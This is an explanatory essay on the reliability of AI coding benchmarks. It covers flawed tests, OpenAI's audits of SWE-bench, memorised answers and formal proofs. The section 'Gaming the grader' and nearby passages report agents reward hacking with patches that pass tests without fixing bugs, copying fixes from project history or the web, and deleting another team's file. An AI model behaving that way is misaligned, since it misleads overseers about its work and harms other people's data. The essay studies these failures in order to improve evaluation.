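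People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The code looks right and compiles, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines a collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

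A formal proof offers a stronger guarantee than a set of tests because it covers every case, while tests cover only a sample. But proofs are harder to use as a general benchmark because someone must first state the task in exact mathematical terms, which can be a large job. According to Xena, the Lean statement of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. A request for software is usually a few sentences of English, and a programmer can turn part of it into tests without defining everything the program should do. Code remains the favoured test because it combines mechanical grading with a large supply of realistic tasks and many paying users.

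### Is checking really easier than producing?

Wei's argument applies where checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) maintains that this is true in most fields, because producing an answer means searching through a vast number of possibilities, while checking means assessing only one. Anyone with a checker can also produce answers by trying candidates until one passes, and the main obstacle is the amount of searching required.

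Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives another example, using graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It is easy to produce two graphs with different structures by giving them different numbers of lines, but checking whether two arbitrary graphs have the same structure can be much harder.

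One reply is that a customer can refuse work that is too hard to check, such as a program that may never stop, and ask for something simpler. A particular fault is also usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. A reviewer who would never have noticed Billsplit's missing cent can confirm the bug by splitting 1,000 cents three ways.

A customer usually wants to know that a program has no serious faults, which is a claim about every input the program might receive. This is harder to check than a single reported bug, and harder still if the producer is under pressure to satisfy the checker, as a model is when its training reward comes from a fixed set of tests. Such a model may learn to produce errors that the tests miss.

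Wei gives the example of a website such as Instagram. Building the site takes a team of engineers years, but Wei writes that any layperson can quickly check whether it works. A layperson can check that photos load, but it takes much more expertise to find out whether the site protects private messages or would survive a sudden rush of visitors.

People disagree partly because they are looking at different sets of tasks. In computer science, the idea that checking is easier than solving owes much to the study of NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check by definition. Coding benchmarks are also built from tasks that are easy to check. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues discarded every pull request that lacked suitable tests. That is partly why the remaining tasks are easy to grade, so they are poor evidence that programming in general is easy to check.

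### The work of writing tests

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) describes writing tests as one of the most repetitive and time-consuming parts of a developer's work. A benchmark built from old pull requests reuses the tests that developers already wrote.

When no suitable tests exist, a designer can ask a model to write them, but those tests need careful checking. *ProgramBench* ran model-written tests on programs that were obviously wrong, and on average 18.5% of the tests for a task passed. Automatic rules against weak tests reduced this to 3.7%.

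*XREPOTEST* (2026) found larger problems when models wrote unit tests for code in several languages. On average, only 57.4% of the tests compiled. Across three languages, the tests detected an average of 3.2% of the small bugs deliberately added to the code, although the figures for one language were minimum estimates. These averages include weak models, and models newer than the strongest ones tested, Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.2, may do better.

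A common measure of test quality is coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. High coverage can be misleading because a test may run a line without checking that its result is correct. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, cites a case in which model-written tests ran every statement of a program but contained no correct check of its output. It also cites evidence that a model shown faulty code may write tests that the faulty code passes.

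In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that, for coding agents, reliably checking a complex solution has become harder than producing it. In the team's view, unit tests take few resources to run and are relatively hard to game, but they capture only "a thin layer of intent".

This is compatible with Wei's account because Wei assumes that good tests already exist. Running them is quick, but deciding what they should require can take judgement and discussion. For example, before a computer could check that Billsplit returns 334, 333 and 333, the maintainer had to decide who pays the odd cent.

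## Faulty tests, memorised answers and gamed graders

Unit tests can require too little or too much. If the only test for Billsplit, the invented bill-splitting program, checked that the shares of 1,000 cents add up to 1,000, a function that charged the whole bill to the first person would pass. This is a false pass, a wrong or incomplete answer that the grader accepts. The maintainer's real test requires too much, since it rejects a patch that gives the odd cent to the last person, even though the issue allows it. This is a false fail, a correct answer that the grader rejects.

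### What grading errors do to a score

Let p be the share of tasks a model truly solves, a the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts, and b the share of its correct answers that the grader rejects. The published score is then:

observed rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones. A model that solves 60% of the tasks scores 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 55%, and a model that solves 50% scores 47.5%. Both scores are too low, and the 10-point lead has shrunk to 7.5 points. In general, if a grader accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, any lead is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which makes real differences harder to tell from chance.

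The same errors inflate the scores of weak models. A model that solved nothing would score 10% on this benchmark, and one that solved every task would score 85%. The two kinds of error would cancel out for a model that actually solved 40% of the tasks.

Grading errors don't change the ranking if the rates of rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones are the same for every model, but they may not be. Consider two models that both solve 60% of the tasks, with a grader that accepts 10% of each model's wrong answers. If the grader rejects 15% of one model's correct answers but only 5% of the other's, they score 55% and 61%. The second model might just choose the function names that the tests expect more often.

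Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, tried to measure both error rates. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it drew 30 random tasks from each of SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, ran 10 model configurations three times on each task, and used a model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones, while DeepSWE's accepted 0.3% and rejected 1.1%. At those rates, a model with a true 10-point lead would appear to lead by 6.75 points on Pro and 9.9 on DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in the comparison, and 30 tasks per benchmark is a small sample.

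### Tests that accept wrong programs

Researchers documented false passes on HumanEval within two years of its release. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which adds tests to an existing benchmark. The researchers gave ChatGPT each reference solution and had it generate difficult inputs. A program then made many variations on these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The researchers also specified which inputs were legitimate for each function, so that solutions would not fail on inputs they were never meant to handle. By their count, EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1.

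One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. The elements happened to come out in the right order on HumanEval's own inputs, but not when EvalPlus supplied [6, 8, 1] as both lists.

The extra tests lowered pass@k across 26 models, with the largest drop between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. They also moved two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, ahead of ChatGPT, which neither had beaten on the original tests. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

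SWE-bench has the same weakness, and estimates of its size vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect. It also cites a study in which researchers read 251 patches by GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed.

More aggressive methods find more errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that first writes tests for any code the fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

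In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote a formal specification (a precise mathematical statement of the required behaviour) for each of the 500 Verified tasks. Around a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test broke the specification on some input. The model's pass rate was 85%, so at face value it fully solved only about 64% of the tasks.

These percentages are shares of the patches that passed, whereas a in the formula is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. In the earlier example, a is 10%, but 4 of every 55 passes, or 7.3%, are false. The studies also used different models and definitions of a wrong patch, so they do not show that the problem has grown over time.

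Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions, because a test written with the reference solution in view may demand details that only that solution has. *SWE-ABS* inspected its new tests before the main evaluation, found such demands in those for 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to revise or remove them.

### OpenAI's two audits

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the total) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

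The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they insisted on a particular way of writing the fix. One task asks for a diagram tool to recognise Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the issue never mentions, so a working solution with a different name fails before any test can run.
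- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the issue did not request. The human fix behind one task in the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues at once. Models received only one of the three but had to pass the tests for all of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are flawed. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. If a model reliably solves those tasks, their tests can be passed, but they might still accept a wrong patch.

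An earlier estimate was much lower. In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%. They began with 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, inspected 40 and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

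Part of the difference comes from the number of tasks examined. If Brand and Denain's rate of 35% applied to OpenAI's 138 tasks, about 48 would be flawed, or just under 10% of the benchmark. The rest comes from OpenAI's higher rate of 59.4%. Brand and Denain deliberately counted even minor mismatches between issue and tests, so leniency probably doesn't explain their lower rate. OpenAI had at least six people review each task, which gave them more chances to notice a flaw. Its selection method may also have favoured flawed tasks, since a model that has to guess an unstated requirement will tend to succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

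OpenAI's second audit, in July 2026, covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as the replacement. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to each repository investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated from these results that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

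The four kinds of flaw were tests that were too strict, tests that checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass, descriptions that left out requirements the tests enforced, and descriptions that were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, where the description called for one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

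OpenAI traces many of these flaws to where the tasks came from. The people who wrote the issues and tests were working together, often through long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one specific change. They had no reason to make the issues complete instructions for an outsider.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose. OpenAI competes on these leaderboards, and The Decoder reports that its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. But Datacurve had also found many false fails in Pro, and the repaired edition by Dan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Leading models solve over 99% of the repaired edition's tasks, although some of the gain over the original may come from better models.

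Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published neither audit's verdicts on individual tasks, so other researchers cannot recalculate old scores without the broken ones.

### How models passed broken tasks

The best score on Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks, which would have been impossible if 30% of the tasks could not be passed. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it must have passed at least 56.

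The explanation is that a broken task is graded unreliably, which can help a model as well as hurt it. Tests that check too little make a task easier, but the engineers identified this as the most common problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). On either count, models must also have passed tasks whose main flaw was a strict test or a poor description.

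Some of those passes were probably good guesses. A model can often infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, and some choices are more natural than others. Most programmers who fixed Billsplit would hand out the leftover cents starting from the top of the list, so most would pass the maintainer's test without knowing about it.

Other passes came from copying. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index in mid-June 2026 because some models had taken the solution from the project's change history. A model may also have seen the answer in training, which would let it pass even a test that is unfair to models that haven't.

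### Evidence of memorised answers

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

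OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every Verified task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. All three reproduced details of some tasks that they could hardly have guessed. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied the corrected line of code and its exact position in the file. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that the human programmer had deleted. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for another task from a fragment of its description.

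This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by disguising the tasks. They reworded each issue, reordered functions within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. They also renamed files, functions and other parts of the project. Django's QuerySet, for instance, might become LedgerSuite. These changes should make little difference to a model that understood the code, but lower the score of one that relied on memory.

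The disguise lowered the scores of four models on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and the new names lowered them more than any other single change. The agents also took more steps, mostly to find their way around the repository. The researchers repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release to check whether the disguise had made the tasks harder. The pass rate held up on these newer tasks, although the agents still needed more steps. Familiarity with the projects therefore seems to account for much of the drop. The four models included smaller ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the size of the effect may differ for the strongest systems.

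A score inflated by familiarity with a project is a poor guide for a company buying a coding assistant for its own private code, which the model has never seen. Such familiarity isn't always a form of cheating, since a programmer who has worked on Django for years also fixes its bugs faster than a newcomer.

Evidence of memorisation on other benchmarks is mixed. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which includes tasks that ask an agent to reorganise existing code without changing its behaviour, reports that successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 bore little resemblance to the originals. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but memory could still have helped in subtler ways, as in the Django task, where GPT-5.2 needed to remember only one name.

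*E2E-SWE* (2026), which asks models to build a whole program from a description, measures the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also appear in the original project. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had more than 50% overlap on between 24 and 30 tasks, and the highest overlap was 98%. Eight other models never reached 50%. Programs that do the same job naturally share some code, but the difference between models suggests that a few had memorised a good deal of public code. The benchmark appeared in September 2026, but new tasks offer little protection against memorisation if the underlying projects are old and public.

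### Fresh tasks and private tasks

One remedy is to test models only on problems that appeared after their training. LiveCodeBench does this with dated programming puzzles, and SWE-rebench with GitHub issues. Each new model makes some older tasks unusable, so the designers have to keep collecting new ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues also think such collections contain too few issues, of too few kinds, to represent work on repositories in general.

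DeepSWE instead uses 113 new tasks written for 91 active projects, with solutions that were never submitted to those projects. Epoch AI notes that the graders were also written by hand, to check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. This approach deals with both faulty tests and memorised fixes, but it takes a lot of skilled work and produces few tasks. At an 80% pass rate, the standard error on 113 tasks is about 3.8 percentage points. Models may still have seen the projects in training, and later models can be trained on the published tasks.

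An agent can look up an answer during the test even when the benchmark is newer than the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination. In its tests on SWE-bench Verified, agents had internet access to install software, and OpenAI's o3 used it on two of 498 tasks to find the fix in a later version of the project. Cutting off the internet, as DeepSWE does, prevents this but also removes a resource that programmers use every day.

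Another option is to keep the tasks secret, but outsiders then have to trust the owner's account of what the benchmark contains. Both of OpenAI's audits depended on access to the tests, and a private benchmark could have just as many broken tasks without anyone noticing. The tasks are also hard to keep secret, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's service has to send them to the developer.

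Designers who publish their tasks can protect them with a password or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI companies find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. OpenAI recommends both, but a canary string only helps if companies look for it. It also doesn't mark other copies of a bug fix, such as the one in Django's own repository.

Ganhotra proposes that every score on a public or private benchmark come with an audit trail. The trail would list known flaws and unstated requirements, describe the checks for leaks, and give a second score on only the tasks that pass those checks. A buyer could then see how much of a model's lead depends on doubtful tasks, although this would not prevent contamination.

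### Gaming the grader

A model can also exploit a weak test without having seen the answer. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, if a grader checks a bug fix only by running certain tests, a model can sometimes pass them without fixing the bug. Reinforcement learning can encourage this because it reinforces a trick that earns the reward just as it would a correct solution.

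In late 2025, CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified records for such cases. It found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks with patches that would clearly not work as real fixes, which added one percentage point to its score. It found no such passes by the other four models it examined. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common, and the search may have missed some successful ones.

Newer results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 computing environments and repeats each variant five times. The tracker reports the average share of runs in which an agent cheated. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 1.1%. Two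 versions of Google's Gemini 4, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

Subtracting these rates from coding scores would be a mistake, because Gray Swan counts other kinds of misconduct as well as fooling a grader. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. How often a model cheats also depends on the opportunities a task offers, and a well-built coding benchmark offers few. The tracker does show that some models cheat far more often than others, so a benchmark with a weak grader could favour the less honest of two equally capable models. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to protect them from contamination, so outsiders cannot check them for flaws.

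### Proofs in place of tests

Better tests reduce all these problems, but no set of tests can try every input. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, illustrate the difficulty with a program that fails on a share ε of possible inputs. The chance that it passes k randomly chosen tests is:

(1 − ε)^k

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests. A skilled tester does better by choosing awkward cases, but still has to think of them.

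One proposal is that benchmarks also require proofs. Each task would come with a formal specification, and the model would submit its program with a proof that the program meets the specification on every permitted input. A proof checker such as Lean would grade the proof.

One of their examples is a bug in SymPy's function for generating derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. This made no difference for lists that were already sorted, but for the list [1, 0], the function accepted [1, 0] as a derangement, although neither item had moved. The project's tests passed despite the bug. A specification of a few lines rules out the bug by requiring every position to differ from the original list.

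Amrollahi and colleagues also tested whether models could supply such proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 small tasks that already had formal specifications, and then had up to 50 attempts to prove each program correct and 50 to prove it wrong. It proved 15% of the programs correct. Another 60% passed their tests, but the model could not prove them correct or wrong. On a harder set of 153 tasks, it proved only one program correct.

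The model did not prove any passing program wrong on either set, and the researchers accept that most of the unsettled programs are probably correct. Their experiment therefore measures how well the model could write proofs, and offers little evidence that the tests passed incorrect programs. The results are also dated, since Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude to produce the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

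A more serious objection is that someone must write the specification, and a proof shows only that the code satisfies it. The SymPy specification requires that every accepted list be a derangement, but not that the function accept every derangement, so a function that rejected every list would satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues kept the specification simple to isolate one bug, but a model under training could exploit the same gap.

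They reply that a specification is easier to review than a collection of tests because it states the intended behaviour in one place. Experts would write it once, and every model could be graded against it. The six specifications they wrote for real SWE-bench bugs had a median length of 28 lines. However, they chose those six for clarity from about twenty attempts, some of which relied on assumptions that did not hold in the rest of the project. They say that programs that span many files, change data as they run or run several processes at once remain an open problem.

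*SWE-Proof* tests the objection on a larger scale. For each Verified task, an automated system wrote a specification, proved that a version of the human fix met it, and checked that the original, faulty code did not. To keep the work manageable, the system modelled only the code that the fix changed. It made assumptions about the existing functions that this code called, and tested those assumptions on many inputs.

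With these specifications, Claude Opus 4.8 raised its pass rate from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other AI systems, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour. For this model, working out exactly what an issue required was harder than writing code to meet a precise requirement.

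The faulty tests in Verified may also explain part of the 10-point gain. Ma and colleagues designed each specification so that any program that met it would pass the hidden tests, and their system consulted those tests while writing it. If a test required something that the issue left out, the specification had to require it too, so a model could learn about it there even though the researchers had screened the specifications for hints about the fix.

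SWE-bench projects are written in Python, but the proofs apply to translated versions of the relevant code, and no proof establishes that the two behave identically. Ma and colleagues compared them on at least 100,000 generated inputs per task, so the guarantee still depends partly on testing.

A formal specification is easy to write for a function as small as Billsplit's. The shares must add up to the total, and no two may differ by more than one cent. But a program could meet this specification and still charge the extra cent to a different person each time, unless the maintainer added a rule about who pays it.

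## What passing tests leaves out of software work

Tests check only what a program does when it runs, so they miss other faults that might lead a maintainer to reject a correct fix. Billsplit's maintainer, for example, might turn one down because it copies the same code into three places or because nobody else on the project could understand it. Most coding benchmarks also provide a written description of the problem, whereas programmers often have to find out what other people want first.

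### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In a study METR published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. They accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their main reason. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The hidden tests had passed 265 of the patches.

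The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents had not been properly instructed to write them.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent about human patches too. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

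After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rates, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even allowing for the noise in their decisions. The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% acceptance rate for human patches is based on only 47 patches and has a standard error of almost 7 points. The true gap could be several points wider or narrower, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain all of it.

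METR recorded three main reasons for rejecting a patch that had passed:

- The patch did not properly fix the issue or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are false passes, which better tests could catch. Poor quality is a different problem, because a maintainer may not want the code even when the tests correctly show that it works.

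The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue properly. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed, but maintainers rejected them for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

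METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. The maintainers looked at 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found tests that were too narrow in about 10% of all tasks, so the assumption may slightly underestimate the models. METR also found that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, but this result is weak, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

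METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review, as Billsplit's volunteer did. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

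A pilot from August 2025 had found a starker contrast on longer tasks. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts, but when METR's reviewers examined 15 of its patches, they judged none ready to merge.

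Four of those 15 patches had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four ready, about a third of the time the original work took. Such estimates are rough, particularly since the reviewers did not maintain the projects, but they are more informative than a plain rejection because a patch that needs 26 minutes of tidying is worth much more than one that has to be thrown away.

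Both projects are large and have high standards, and METR points out that plenty of software is held to lower standards. But missing tests were the most common fault among the passing patches in the pilot, and the maintainers in the later study had agreed to overlook that fault. Maintainers who required tests would probably have accepted even fewer of the patches.

### Writing a maintainer's judgement down

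Maintainers' time is expensive, and METR would need more of it for every new model. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues tried to collect maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. They worked with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require of a patch. The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's general rules on testing, formatting and style.

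Several graders then check the patch. Hidden tests show whether it works, and the project's tools check that it builds and is properly formatted. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. The grading software can also limit which files the agent changes and how many lines it adds. A model judge assesses qualities such as readability. For some complex tasks, a model also adapts the hidden tests to the function names the agent chose, which avoids a kind of false failure common in SWE-bench.

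The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The benchmark score therefore does not measure the share of patches a maintainer would accept. For example, a model that meets every blocker on half the tasks and earns 90% of the available credit on those scores 45%.

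One published task shows how demanding a blocker can be. In a C++ project, the agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING, which adds the word "warning" to a message and prints it to standard error, and then use it for every warning in the code. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used LOG_WARNING for the first line and sent the rest directly to standard error.

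The output is the same as if the whole message had gone through LOG_WARNING, so no test of the program's behaviour would find a fault. But if a programmer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made proper use of LOG_WARNING a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

The task description requires the function in every warning but does not specify how to handle long ones. OpenAI's audits counted tests that enforced unstated requirements as flawed. Lu and colleagues defend such requirements, arguing that a good contributor would infer them from the codebase, and the rule in this case has a practical reason. Other cases will be less clear. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a blocker may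 partly reflect its writer's taste.

Each task's author tested the rubric by trying to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, and then by writing a valid solution unlike the original to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than on other leading benchmarks, but they keep the tasks private, so outsiders cannot check this figure or judge whether the blockers are fair.

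At launch, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. On the 100 hardest, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3%.

Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition particularly emphasized thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should work out for itself. For instance, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

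The new version separates the models much more clearly. Eight models that scored 43.9% to 54.6% on version 1.1 scored 17.7% to 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped 9 points to 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra dropped 10.5 points to 42.8%, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, dropped 26.5 points to 17.7%. The weaker models may have been better at following detailed instructions than at filling gaps in them. But the tasks also became larger, and the published scores do not distinguish the two effects.

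Cognition sells a coding agent, but its own SWE-2 model lost more than half its score on the new version, so the company did not obviously design the benchmark to favor itself. Still, independent results are scarce. Epoch AI's page on the earlier version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard and notes that different models ran in different harnesses.

### Code that other people will change

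The LOG_WARNING blocker is based on a prediction that someone will change the code later. A benchmark can test this directly by having the same agent keep changing its own program. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) does this with long tasks divided into stages. It tests the program's behaviour and also measures verbosity and "structural erosion", a decline in how well the code is organised. Quality problems accumulated as the agents kept working on their programs.

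If Billsplit's users asked for tips, then for discounts, then for a way to leave one person out of the drinks bill, an agent could satisfy each request by copying the splitting function and altering the copy. Every version would pass its tests, but a later change to the rule about the odd cent would have to be made correctly in four places. SWE-bench would not detect this problem because each of its tasks ends after one change, and no one has to build on the result.

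METR considers the possibility that tidy code will matter less once agents do most of the maintenance, because agents can hold more in short-term memory than people and can rewrite the same thing repeatedly without tedium. METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, since good structure and documentation seem useful to anyone working on a large project. If an agent's own earlier code makes its later work harder, that would support METR's view.

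Security is also easy to overlook when code counts as finished once it passes its tests. A unit test usually checks that a feature works for someone using it as intended, while an attacker looks for an input the programmer never considered. If Billsplit stored each group's bills online, its tests could confirm that members can open their bill without checking whether strangers can open it too.

FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches among its tasks. During their preparation, an AI agent auditing the reference solutions found a vulnerability in a project's own code, which people at Cognition confirmed and reported to the maintainers. Experienced developers had accepted this insecure code, so neither a maintainer's approval nor a set of passing tests is strong evidence that code is secure. This single case doesn't show how often AI-written code is insecure, or whether it is less secure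 than code written by people.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In SWE-bench, the agent gets the whole issue at the start and nobody interrupts it. But people who use coding assistants often begin with a vague request, look at the result and then ask for something else. At least three benchmarks from 2026 use a language model to simulate this kind of user.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE Atlas and gives the full instructions to a simulated user instead of the agent. The user starts with a brief, incomplete request, inspects the agent's work and reveals the remaining requirements one at a time. The researchers modeled this user on the most common type of user in a collection of real coding sessions, a terse senior developer they call the "Expert Nitpicker". Each task's original grader marks the finished code,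 so the results are directly comparable with those from the ordinary version of the task.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with full instructions and 26.7% in conversation. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and its cost per attempt rose from $2.78 to $9.84. In a separate comparison, each model solved only 29.3% of the tasks with a plainer simulated user who provided requirements when asked, so the difficult user was not the main cause of the drop.

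Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label the faults in 287 failed attempts. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes, and about another third were for requirements the agent had been given earlier and forgot. A further 12% were for requirements that the graders checked but the simulated user never mentioned. Those are faults in the benchmark, so the effect of conversation is probably somewhat smaller than the raw scores suggest.

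In another benchmark, more conversation leads to higher scores. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks with a simulated user whose manner changes from one message to the next. The user may describe a symptom precisely, complain only that "the export looks off", or confidently blame the wrong part of the program. These patterns come from 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Tests run after every turn, and the user's next message depends partly on the results.

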